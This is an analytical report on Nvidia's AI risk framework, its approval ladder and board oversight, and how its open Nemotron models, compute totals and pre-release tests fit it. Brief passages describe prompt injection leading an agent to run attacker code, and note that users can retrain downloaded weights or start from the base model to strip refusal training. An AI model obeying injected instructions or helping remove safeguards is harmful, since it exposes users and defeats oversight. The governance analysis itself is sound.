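Very different hazards can also get the same score. If Quill often produces garbled text that users spot at once, engineers might grade the fault as frequent, transient, rapid, easily detectable and uniform, for a score of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9. If it very rarely reveals a patient's diagnosis, they might grade that fault as permanent, rapid, latent and uniform, for a score of 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. A team that ranked its work by score would have no reason to fix the leak first.

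Engineers have known about these problems for years from FMEA, which traditionally used a similar formula. Teams graded each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three grades to get a "risk priority number". The grades only rank failures, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues conclude that multiplying them is "mathematically flawed". They cite Bowles, who found that only 120 of the 1,000 numbers on the scale can occur and that some of them arise from 24 different combinations of grades.

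Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance* (2020) compares two manufacturing defects. One is graded 10 for severity, 8 for probability and 3 for detection, and the other is graded 3, 8 and 10. Multiplying the grades gives 240 for both, but the first defect can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance. Under the old method, companies had to address any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score.

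The car industry, one of Nvidia's markets, has since moved away from the multiplied score. The American industry body AIAG (2019) replaced the risk priority number with "action priority" tables in a joint handbook with its German counterpart. VDA QMC's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2023), from the German association's quality centre, describes the same change. Teams now look up the combination of grades in a table to see how urgently they should act. The tables give most weight to severity, then probability, then detection.

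Nvidia could do the same with its five terms, and a table would keep a low frequency from offsetting catastrophic severity. But Nvidia would first need a better measure of severity, because duration and speed of onset can't distinguish the loss of one patient's records from the loss of a million patients' records.

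## Who approves a model and who can stop it

Nvidia sets no maximum hazard score, so someone has to judge whether a product is safe enough to release. The product's MR level determines who makes that judgment.

### The approval ladder

Simkin and colleagues set out these requirements:

| Level | What engineers must produce | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| MR5 | A complete DRA | An independent committee, "e.g. NVIDIA's AI ethics committee" |
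| MR4 | A complete DRA | The business unit leader |
| MR3 | A record of safeguards and test results, with periodic review | Nobody named |
| MR1 and MR2 | A record of test results | Nobody named |

The biggest difference is between MR3 and MR4, because nobody has to approve a product at MR3 or below. MR3 includes the surgical instrument detector, the perception module of an automated vehicle and software that searches for new medicines. Nvidia doesn't specify who carries out the periodic reviews at that level or how often they happen.

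Other parts of the company may still catch a dangerous MR3 product. Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) mentions technical committees that oversee product safety, as well as approval processes for datasets and model requirements that teams must complete before any release. Nvidia doesn't explain how these checks relate to the MR levels, or whether the people who run them can reject a model as too risky.

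For MR5, the committee approves the risk assessment, but Simkin and colleagues don't say that it also approves the release. A committee could agree that a model had been assessed thoroughly and still think that nobody should release it. They are clearer about MR4, giving an example in which the unit leader has to approve a product before its release. Nvidia probably intends the committee's approval to work the same way, but it is odd to leave this unclear for the highest level.

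### The AI ethics committee

Nvidia has published very little about the committee. In its sustainability report, Nvidia describes an internal body that "advises on generative AI development" and draws its members from the engineering, business, research, public policy and legal departments. A Head of AI & Legal Ethics leads the company's wider work on trustworthy AI, but Nvidia doesn't say whether that person chairs the committee.

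The members' names, the committee's reporting line and its voting rules are not public. The committee is not known to have approved, delayed or rejected any model. It may still be active, because companies rarely publicise products they decided not to release.

The two descriptions of the committee are hard to reconcile, because an adviser can be overruled but a product that needs the committee's approval can't go ahead without it. The committee may do both jobs, advising on most products and deciding on those at MR5, but Nvidia hasn't explained this. It is also unclear what "independent" means. All the members seem to work for Nvidia, so the committee can be independent of the team that built a model but not of the company that wants to release it. No published rule requires members from the business side to step aside when the committee considers their own products.

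Nvidia is much more open about how it oversees other subjects. The same sustainability report covers complaints about misconduct and the company's environmental and social work:

| | Misconduct complaints | Sustainability | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the internal committee | The chief financial officer and the heads of operations and human resources | Executives from legal, finance, operations and human resources, among others | Departments only |
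| Board committee that oversees the work | Nominating and governance | Nominating and governance | None named |
| Outside check | An auditor reviews cases every quarter | Auditors check selected figures | None named |

An outsider can therefore trace how a bribery complaint would reach the board, but not how a dispute about a dangerous model would.

### When a product moves up a level

Nvidia's example of a product that moves from transportation to defence shows how approval changes when a level rises. Suppose that the product is the perception module, and that an army later asks for more:

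1. Nvidia sells the module for delivery vans. It is at MR3, so engineers record their safeguards and test results, and nobody has to approve the release.
2. An army wants the module for supply trucks with human drivers. The engineers repeat the PRA, and defence raises the level to MR4. They must now complete a DRA, and the business unit leader must approve the military version before Nvidia releases it.
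3. The army then asks Nvidia for a complete system that drives the trucks without anyone's approval. The system scores 5 for autonomy, so its DRA needs approval from an independent committee.

The process works only if someone notices the change and starts a reassessment. The software in the second step may be identical to the version in the vans, so a check for modified code would find nothing. The people most likely to know about the army's order want to sell the module, and a reassessment gives them more work and could end in a refusal. Periodic reviews should eventually catch a case they miss.

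The stricter rules also apply only to the new version. That makes sense here, because the vans are no more dangerous than before. But Nvidia also repeats an assessment when a hazard turns out to be severe or frequent. If the vans had started failing to detect cyclists, the unit leader could hold back the next version while the faulty one stayed on the road. Simkin and colleagues suggest steps for a product already in use, such as returning to an earlier version or, as a last resort, withdrawing it, but they don't make anyone responsible for ordering these steps.

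### Leaders who approve their own products

At MR4, the business unit leader who approves a product may also be responsible for selling it. That leader must meet deadlines and keep customers, and a delay hurts the unit's results immediately, while a rare accident may never happen.

Pay could add to the pressure. Nvidia (2026) reports in its proxy statement to shareholders that performance pay for its top executives in the 2026 fiscal year depended on revenue, operating income and shareholder returns. None of these targets reflects model safety, except indirectly if an accident damages the business. Unit leaders below the top executives may have other targets, but Nvidia doesn't disclose any.

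It still makes sense to involve the unit leader, who knows the product and its customers better than a distant committee does and controls the staff and money needed to fix a problem. Putting one person's name on the decision also makes it harder for that person to blame someone else later. The weakness is that Simkin and colleagues don't require anyone outside the unit to check the leader's decision.

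Nvidia replies that its models are too varied for "rigid, one-size-fits-all frameworks". It prefers a flexible approach based on oversight, which it believes leaves room for innovation. The number of releases supports this argument. Nvidia says in its sustainability report that it publishes nearly one new model or dataset a day on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A central committee could not study all of them closely, and a shop camera needs different tests from a chatbot.

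However, the variety of products is a reason to vary the controls, and much less a reason to vary who makes the decision. The same approval ladder already covers every product. Nvidia could require a second signature at MR4, from a risk team outside the business unit, and still let each unit choose its own tests and safeguards. Only products at MR4 would need it, so most daily releases might not be affected.

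### Who can pause development

Simkin and colleagues also write that Nvidia has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and that separate risk management teams have "the authority and expertise to intervene" in development schedules, launch decisions and strategic planning.

The second protection could solve the problem with unit leaders, but Nvidia doesn't specify what "intervene" means. If a risk team can block a launch, a leader's approval is no longer enough to release a product. But intervening could also mean objecting in a meeting, in which case the leader could still release the product.

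Suppose testers find that Quill, a hypothetical chatbot, can write working attack code. The risk team wants to pause the project, but the unit leader has promised customers a release next month.

The team's first difficulty is that no test result or hazard score requires a pause. Simkin and colleagues list events that trigger a reassessment, but a pause happens only "when necessary", so the team has to persuade others that it is necessary. The Seoul commitments were meant to prevent this argument by having companies set thresholds in advance. Simkin and colleagues cite Alaga and colleagues' *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which proposes a pausing scheme based on model evaluations, but only to support warning other developers about a hazard.

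If the risk team and the unit leader can't agree, someone more senior has to decide, but Nvidia doesn't say who. It would probably be the chief executive, who, according to the proxy statement, has primary responsibility for running the company. Nvidia also gives the losing side no formal way to appeal.

The closest substitute is a complaints hotline hosted by an outside company. Anyone can use it anonymously, and Nvidia forbids retaliation against people who report a concern in good faith. But Nvidia investigates complaints to find out whether someone broke a rule, and a manager who releases a risky model may not have broken any. The internal committee for such complaints includes the chief financial officer, Colette Kress. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reports that she became interim chief executive on 12 November 2026 and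 kept her finance role. If the committee's membership hasn't changed, a complaint about her decision as chief executive could go to a committee she sits on.

### What the board oversees

The board of directors could settle such a dispute, but Simkin and colleagues give it no role. Nvidia's May 2026 proxy statement lists "Business model, including AI" and product safety among the risks that the full board oversees. None of the board's three committees at the time (audit, pay, and nominations and governance) had AI risk among its listed duties. The board keeps direct control of any risk it hasn't delegated, so responsibility for dangerous models appears to lie with the full board.

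That gives the subject some status, but the full board has little time for it. The board met five times in the 2026 fiscal year and also had to consider strategy, supply chains, acquisitions and the rest of the business. After reviewing its own work that year, it chose subjects to focus on, including AI regulations and the use of AI. The proxy statement doesn't describe how a particular model would come before the directors.

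Nvidia's management assesses the company's main risks once a year and reports them to the board. The assessment is designed to find threats to Nvidia's long-term health and strategic goals. A model that helps someone attack a hospital would count as a risk if Nvidia expected lawsuits or lost sales, but the harm to the hospital might not count by itself. Nvidia has no single head of compliance and divides that work among its senior managers.

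### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as a one-page voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

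The signatories promise four layers of protection, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out in detail. The table compares them with what Nvidia had already published:

| Promise in the accord | What Nvidia had already described |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) during training and use | Risk assessments and stress tests, including for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons |
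| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that problems get fixed | Risk teams that can "intervene", and an internal audit department |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside tools for testing high-risk models, but no outside auditor |
| An independent board committee that oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports | Oversight by the full board |

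The accord would therefore fill two of the largest gaps in Nvidia's framework. An outside tool can't replace an outside auditor, because Nvidia's developers can decide when to use the tool and what to do about the results. A board committee would give the risk team in the Quill dispute somewhere to take its case, if the team could report to it directly.

The first promise also covers more than Nvidia's list of hazards, which leaves out loss of control. Under it, companies must have controls to stop their models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.

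Nvidia would find it hard to argue that the accord doesn't apply to it, because the text that Huang signed includes the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as IANS reports. The argument would be that the accord concerns companies that develop and deploy frontier models, and Nvidia's 2025 framework states that it has no frontier model in development.

Nvidia is not known to have taken any public step specifically to carry out the accord. It has not announced an external auditor for its models or a board committee to oversee their safety, though it could have changed a committee's duties without announcing it. The accord is not legally binding, and Huang resigned as chief executive and director six weeks after signing it, so Kress or a permanent successor will have to decide how seriously to take it.

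On 17 November 2026, Nvidia created a board committee, the National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, to oversee security policy, export controls and trade risks. Nvidia's announcement mentioned neither the accord nor the safety of its models. The committee is more likely a response to pressure over chip sales than to either. Observer reports that a Senate letter six days earlier had cited claims that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024.

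The committee's design would still suit the accord well. It has three directors, meets at least once a quarter and hires independent experts. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so they can raise a problem with directors even if the chief executive disagrees. Nvidia could give its AI risk teams the same right by widening the committee's duties or setting up a similar committee for models.

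## How Nvidia's open models fit the risk levels

The MR level determines who has to approve a model, and Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a level for any Nemotron model. Outsiders can still work out which levels would be defensible, because Nvidia releases its models with detailed descriptions. For the largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, it also matters whether the model counts as "frontier".

### Two meanings of "frontier"

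Simkin and colleagues use "frontier" in two ways. In their summary, they define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that exceeds the most advanced existing ones. When they explain the PRA, they equate frontier models with MR5, which a product can reach through a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" or high autonomy. Under the PRA, a weak general chatbot is therefore a frontier model, and so is a new model that exactly equals the world's best at every task. Neither fits the summary's definition, because neither exceeds the most advanced existing models.

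The definition in the summary is also hard to apply. Engineers carry out the PRA during design, when nobody can know how the finished model will compare with its competitors. Simkin and colleagues don't specify which tests a model must lead, and a model can lead on some tests but not others. If a competitor released a better model a week before Nvidia's launch, Nvidia's model would no longer count as a frontier model, even though it would be just as capable as before.

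Nvidia uses the word "frontier" more freely for its products. Ultra's model card (Nvidia, 2026) calls the model a "frontier-scale large language model", and an announcement on Nvidia's investor site claimed that it "delivers frontier-level intelligence". When Nvidia launched the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, it still distinguished Nemotron from "frontier-level models" and suggested dividing work between them.

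"Frontier-scale" could simply mean that Ultra is very large. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the Nemotron family, describes the case for the models as "economic rather than a claim to top a leaderboard". The results support that modest reading. For Ultra's release, Nvidia compared it with three open models from Chinese developers:

| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM 5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5 |
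|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 82% | 77% | 74% | 78% |
| Working as an agent (PinchBench) | 91% | 84% | 91% | 89% |
| Professional tasks with search (ProfBench) | 56% | 46% | 56% | 53% |
| Long-term planning (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 33% | 40% | 29% | 30% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 54% | 64% | 67% | 53% |
| Office work (GDPVal-AA, a rating) | 1,448 | 1,594 | 1,508 | 1,192 |

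Ultra leads or ties for the lead on half of these tests, but it is third on command-line and office work. Nvidia chose the tests and ran its own model, so the table is unlikely to understate Ultra's abilities. Ultra has a clearer advantage in speed. In its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia claims only "on-par accuracy" with the same three models but says Ultra produces text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast.

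The best closed models were further ahead. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, without tools, scored 91.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection written by specialists. Nvidia reports 87.0% and 26.7% for Ultra, which came out about half a year later. The companies ran the tests separately, so small differences mean little, but the gap on Humanity's Last Exam is large, at almost 11 points. *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* (박, 2026), an article for the Korean news site iNews24, ranks Ultra among the best American open models but below the best Chinese ones.

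Ultra is therefore not a frontier model under Nvidia's definition. It would not be one under the Seoul commitments either, even though they also cover models that match the most capable ones. Ultra's release is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 statement that it had no frontier model in development. But Nvidia's definition sets such a high bar that the company could publish the most capable open model in the world and still have no frontier model, as long as one closed model remained more capable.

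### Three possible levels for Ultra

MR5 doesn't depend on a model's rank, so Ultra can still belong there. Nvidia's own model card supports three different answers:

| Nvidia's wording in the card | Matching entry in the grid | Level | What Nvidia would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Text generation, reasoning, and chat" | Text generation | MR2 | Record the test results |
| A list of six uses, including code generation and customer service | Wide variety of distinct capabilities | MR4 | Complete a DRA and get the business unit leader's approval |
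| A "general purpose" model for agents, chatbots and "other AI-powered applications" | Wide variety of undefined capabilities | MR5 | Complete a DRA and get an independent committee's approval |

An MR2 rating for Ultra matches the wording of one line in the model card but little else. The rating also requires engineers to score Ultra as a model with no intended industry. In its fact sheet, however, Nvidia says that legal, healthcare, finance and government users choose Nemotron because they can run it on their own computers. Healthcare alone scores 3 for use case, so Ultra would be rated MR3 or higher if Nvidia counted the customers it advertises to.

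MR4 is easier to defend because Nvidia does list what Ultra is for. However, elsewhere in the card Nvidia offers the model for "other AI-powered applications", which leaves its uses open. A developer who builds a tutor, a tool for investigating fraud or a tool for finding software flaws would be using Ultra as intended.

MR5 is the best fit. Simkin and colleagues put frontier models there because they may have harmful capabilities and operate in an "undefined domain", and both reasons apply to a general model a few months behind the leaders. Autonomy alone could also put Ultra at MR5. The PRA is supposed to reflect what a product is designed to do, and Nvidia designed Ultra to run agents. The company recommends the model for "long-running autonomous agentic tasks" and trained it to work inside particular agent programs, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. This intended use counts against an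 autonomy score of 1, which engineers could defend on the grounds that a file of weights does nothing until someone builds an agent around it.

Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia stores all relevant data from its risk evaluation in its model cards, but Ultra's card doesn't include an MR level, a hazard score, a residual risk or the name of anyone who approved the release. Nvidia does confirm in the card that the model met its "quality standards", but doesn't explain what they are.

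The card comes closest to a DRA in its list of known risks. Nvidia warns that Ultra is more susceptible to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. In an agent without good safeguards, this could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. This is a hazard as the framework defines it, with a cause and a consequence, but Nvidia doesn't estimate how often it happens or how much its controls reduce it. Nvidia also marks "life critical impact" as not applicable, although it recommends the model for "high-stakes analytical workloads".

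Nvidia may have rated Ultra below MR4, in which case it didn't need anyone's approval. Or it may have completed a DRA and kept it private, or released the model without applying the framework. The published documents don't rule out any of these. No DRA or committee approval for any other Nemotron model appears to be public either.

### Promises that end with the download

Simkin and colleagues admit that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" when people can download a model. Four of the protections they describe depend on Nvidia keeping control of the weights:

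| Protection | While only Nvidia has the weights | After anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to the weights | Nvidia chooses which employees can handle them | Anyone can copy and share them |
| Limit retraining | Nvidia can block it in its own tools | Users can retrain with any tool |
| Restrict the model to a tested use | Nvidia can block other requests | Users can remove the restriction |
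| Withdraw the model | Nvidia can shut down access | Existing copies keep working |

Under the framework, only essential staff will "initially" have access to the weights of a model with frontier capabilities. This wording allows a later open release, but Simkin and colleagues don't say what has to happen before the restriction ends. They also suggest offering a model to a small audience first and expanding access as Nvidia learns about its risks. Nvidia opened the trial service for Ultra and published the model's weights on the same day. Offering only the service for the first few weeks would have let Nvidia look for misuse while it could still cut off users' access.

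From the start, the limit on retraining has covered only frontier models in one product, NeMo Customizer. It is meant to stop users from training a model on dangerous tasks or making it refuse fewer requests. Nvidia has published instructions for retraining Ultra with three of its other tools: NeMo Automodel, Megatron Bridge and NeMo RL. Some of the recipes use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and so needs much less computing power than retraining the whole model.

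Nvidia also released Ultra's base version, which hasn't gone through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That training included about 135,000 safety examples in English and six other languages. Someone who wants a version that wasn't trained to refuse can start from the base model. They would have to train it to follow instructions, but Nvidia has published much of the data for that.

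The third protection can affect a model's MR level. Engineers can move a model from MR5 to MR4 if they test it for a defined use and technically prevent any other use. Nvidia could do this for a version of Ultra on its own servers, for example by accepting only questions about chip design. Nvidia couldn't restrict the downloadable file this way, because the user controls the software around it. Ultra's licence also permits commercial use and places no restrictions on what people do with the model's output. If Ultra starts at MR5, the downloadable version has to stay at that level.

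Simkin and colleagues describe removing a model from the market, or deleting it, as a last resort. Nvidia can delete its own copy, but by August 2026 people were downloading the 50 most popular Nemotron repositories on Hugging Face about 19 million times a month. That figure includes repeated downloads, so it overstates the number of separate copies, but Nvidia clearly couldn't trace them all. Nvidia lists 18 outside companies that host Nemotron models. It also promotes the models for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, so a recall notice would reach those computers only if someone brought it there.

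Nvidia kept more control over some of its training data than over the weights. Its agreement for the main pre-training datasets lets either side end it with 30 days' notice. The user then has 14 days to delete every copy and must certify that they have done so. A similar clause for the weights would give Nvidia a legal way to ask known companies to stop using a dangerous model, though it wouldn't stop a criminal.

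The best defence of Ultra's release is that withholding it would have achieved little. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were already available to download and scored at least 10 points higher on command-line work, a skill useful for cyberattacks. Someone looking for a model to misuse would probably have chosen one of them. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient records on its own computers and let outside researchers study the model without asking Nvidia's permission.

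This defence applies to a model that trails its open rivals, but it would be much weaker for one that overtook them. Nvidia can still filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and test it before publication. Once the model is published, Nvidia has no reliable way to correct a mistake, so the approval decision matters more than it would for a service that Nvidia can switch off.

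### Robots, vehicles and biology

Nvidia also publishes models for specialised fields. GR00T 2 controls robots, and Alpamayo 2 Edge drives industrial vehicles and mobile robots. CodonFM and La-Proteina belong to its biology range, while Kumo models make predictions from business records. The table applies the grid to each model as a downloadable file, on the assumption that a file without an agent scores 1 for autonomy:

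| Model | Use case | Capabilities | Autonomy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2 | 3 (robotics) | 2 (visual reasoning) | 1 | MR3 |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 3 (transportation) | 2 (visual reasoning) | 1 | MR3 |
| CodonFM 5B | 3 (healthcare) | 3 (molecule discovery) | 1 | MR3 |
| La-Proteina | 3 (healthcare) | 3 (molecule discovery) | 1 | MR3 |
| Kumo | 2 (financial services) | 1 (closest to recommendation) | 1 | MR2 |

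On these scores, nobody has to approve any of the five models before Nvidia publishes them.

The autonomy score is the most doubtful for the two models that control machines. Nvidia's December 2026 announcement describes combining GR00T 2 with a reasoning agent that breaks a job into steps, directs the robot and tries again when it drops something. With this setup, a robot assembled each of three toys in at least 97% of trials. A robot that does this without asking anyone scores 5 for autonomy, as does a mining truck that drives itself with Alpamayo. If Nvidia built the complete machine, it would need a committee's approval. But if Nvidia publishes the model and a customer builds the machine, Nvidia can rate its own part MR3, and the customer doesn't have to follow the framework.

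An open release also makes it harder for Nvidia to notice when a model's use changes. Alpamayo 2 Edge works with four-legged robots that an army might want, and defence use would raise it to MR4. Nvidia would have an order to examine if an army bought a product, but it may not find out if an army downloads a free model, and then nothing would prompt a reassessment.

The biology models raise a different problem. Nvidia says CodonFM "learns the rules of RNA" to help researchers design medicines. RNA carries the instructions that cells use to make proteins, and the new 5-billion-parameter version finds small changes in those instructions that can affect health. La-Proteina designs three-dimensional protein structures atom by atom, which can lead to better medicines and enzymes. But some toxins are proteins, so this kind of tool could in principle help someone make a harmful one.

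Simkin and colleagues name biological and chemical weapons among the hazards of frontier models, and suggest adapting MoleculeNet, a public chemistry benchmark, to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds. But a specialised biology model isn't general-purpose, so it can't be a frontier model under their definition, and at MR3 nobody has to approve its release. Nvidia may run such checks anyway, and a person would still need laboratory skills and materials to make anything from a design. But "molecule discovery" covers both a harmless drug-screening tool and one that could design a poison, and Nvidia could require a specialist to approve the release of the second.

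Compute thresholds would be worse than Nvidia's grid at finding these models. At 5 billion parameters, CodonFM would need to train on more than 300 trillion tokens, the small units a model divides its data into, to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The revoked US executive order tried to solve this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. CodonFM would reach that threshold at about 3 trillion tokens. Nvidia's grid doesn't depend on size, so it gives a small biology model a higher risk rating than a chatbot that engineers enter as "text generation".

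Kumo shows the opposite weakness, because its use sounds harmless but may not be. Nvidia suggests using the models to recommend restaurants and to predict credit risk. A biased credit model could unfairly reject large numbers of people, and the framework lists discrimination at scale as one of its four frontier hazards. Yet it gives financial services a score of only 2, so engineers would just have to record their test results.

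### Ultra's training compute and the law

Nvidia dismissed compute thresholds, but the laws that now apply to advanced models use them. The usual estimate for a language model is:

Training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and trained on about 20 trillion tokens, which gives 6.6 × 10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the EU's threshold. Using its 550 billion total parameters instead would overstate the figure tenfold.

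In the model card, Nvidia also gives the size of the training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. This number is lower probably because Nvidia trained Ultra on some of the text more than once. Compute depends on how much text the model processed, including repeats, so 20 trillion is the right figure to use.

| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3 billion | 25 trillion | 4.5 × 10^23 |
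| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Ultra with Nano's token count | 55 billion | 25 trillion | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Ultra at the EU's threshold | 55 billion | 30.3 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |

Nvidia had planned to train Ultra for longer. After about 16 trillion tokens, Ultra's errors began to rise, and engineers couldn't find the cause. They went back to a copy saved at about 15 trillion tokens, began the final phase of training early and cut the total to 20 trillion. Nvidia doesn't give the original target in its account of the problem. If Ultra had trained on 25 trillion tokens, as Nano did according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it would still have stayed below the EU's threshold.

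The estimate covers only the main training run. The EU AI Act also counts later training and the creation of artificial training data. Most of these additions look small:

- Training on very long documents added 33 billion tokens, and training on example answers added up to 70 billion. Together they increase the total by about 0.5%.
- If a model with 22 billion active parameters wrote a trillion tokens of training data, that would add less than 1%.
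- Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores, could add more. Ultra would have had to generate and learn from nearly 8 trillion tokens to close the gap that way.

Nvidia hasn't published how much reinforcement learning it did, and it also trained more than ten specialised models to teach Ultra. The total is probably still below 10^25, but outsiders can't confirm that.

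Three laws use thresholds of this kind:

| Law | Threshold | Tokens at which Ultra would reach it | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | 30 trillion | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 303 trillion | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 303 trillion | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

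Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. This wording, which the Seoul commitments also use, covers a model that only equals the most advanced ones, while Nvidia's definition does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

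The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Nvidia wasn't among the signatories the Commission listed in August 2025, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Nvidia doesn't appear to have signed since. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so Nvidia has had little practical reason to sign that part for Ultra.

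The full duties in California and New York apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations of training compute. Nvidia easily meets the revenue condition, but Ultra used less than a tenth of that compute. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a framework under SB 53, and the law doesn't require one unless the company trains, or starts to train, a model above the compute threshold.

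Ultra is probably below all three legal thresholds, but the most natural reading of Nvidia's own grid puts it at the highest level. If Nvidia follows its framework, it must therefore do more for Ultra than these laws require. However, nobody outside Nvidia can check which MR level it chose, whereas regulators can check the legal thresholds by demanding a company's compute records.

### How large Nemotron 4 could be

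Nvidia describes Nemotron 4 as a family of "open, frontier multimodal models", which handle more than text. Nemotron 4 Super is due first, followed by Ultra and Lightning versions. Nvidia hasn't announced their sizes. Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival leading AI models* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, in which employees said the largest version would have at least 1 trillion parameters. Nvidia confirmed that it was working on Nemotron 4 but didn't confirm the details.

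The total says little about training compute without the number of active parameters. Three possibilities show how much the answer varies if the model trains on 20 trillion tokens, as Ultra did:

| Active parameters | Operations | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, as in Kimi K2.6, which also has 1 trillion in total | 3.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 55 billion, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10^24 | No |
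| 100 billion, the same share of the total as in Ultra | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

Even the largest of these would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the American thresholds. Money is unlikely to stop Nvidia. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Nemotron 3.5 Just Launched* repeats The Information's claim that Nvidia has capped spending on cloud computing for Nemotron at $7 billion through its 2028 fiscal year. 10^26 operations would cost about $530 million, under the rough assumptions that A100 chips cost $2 an hour and run at a third of their top speed.

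Nemotron 4 could also fall outside Nvidia's definition of a frontier model, even if Nvidia calls it one in announcements. 박 reports that the company wants to compete with the best open models, not surpass the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. If it succeeds, the argument that worked for Ultra won't apply to Nemotron 4, because people who want to misuse an open model won't have a better one to choose.

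Cyberattacks are the clearest concern. Two security companies, ReversingLabs and Veracode, are joining the Nemotron Coalition to help improve American open models' performance on cybersecurity tasks. Attackers can exploit flaws with the same skills that defenders need to find and fix them. Nvidia names cyber offence as a frontier hazard, so it has a reason to score that hazard for Nemotron 4 before publishing the weights, even if it decides that the model isn't "frontier".

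Jensen Huang, who signed the White House accord, may make the decision. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* reports that Huang, who resigned in November 2026, was back as chief executive by the time of the announcement. Nemotron 4 is the first major release to which Nvidia could apply the protections he promised in the accord.

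## Testing before release and what Nvidia publishes

Nvidia can't recall an open model, so it has to find dangerous abilities before it publishes the weights. Simkin and colleagues promise "comprehensive testing" for this purpose. Engineers run public benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. Red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave, look for problems that the benchmarks miss. Garak, an automated scanner, tries many known tricks.

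Nvidia also interviews its engineers, because someone who works with a model every day may notice an odd ability before testing reveals it. During development, when the model changes often, engineers can save computing power by accepting 50% confidence in a result. Simkin and colleagues suggest 95–99% for figures in a model card.

### Which benchmark fits which hazard

Simkin and colleagues name ten benchmarks and concede that few public ones directly measure frontier risks. Eight of them relate to one of the four frontier hazards:

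| Hazard | Benchmark | What it measures | Ready to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | MBPP | Writing short Python programs | No, engineers would have to add malicious code patterns |
| Weapons of mass destruction | WMDP | Knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Yes, as a stand-in for weapons knowledge |
| Weapons of mass destruction | MoleculeNet | Predicting the properties of molecules | No, engineers would have to adapt it to toxic compounds |
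| Persuasion and manipulation | TruthfulQA, FEVER, GLUE | Avoiding misconceptions, checking claims, understanding sentences | Yes, according to Nvidia |
| Discrimination at scale | BBQ, BOLD | Stereotypes in answers and in longer texts | Yes |

WMDP is the most useful of these for catastrophic risks. Its multiple-choice questions leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, but they include cybersecurity, so Nvidia could also use it to test models for cyber offence capabilities. MBPP is a poor substitute because it consists of beginners' exercises, while an attacker has to find flaws in large programs that other people wrote.

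*Fortress*, a safety benchmark from the AI training data supplier Scale AI, distinguishes WMDP, which measures what a model knows about dangerous subjects, from its own test of whether a model's safeguards hold when someone asks for help with them. A company that offers a model only through an API needs both results. For an open-weight model, the knowledge result matters more, because users can train the model to stop refusing but can't easily add expertise that it lacks.

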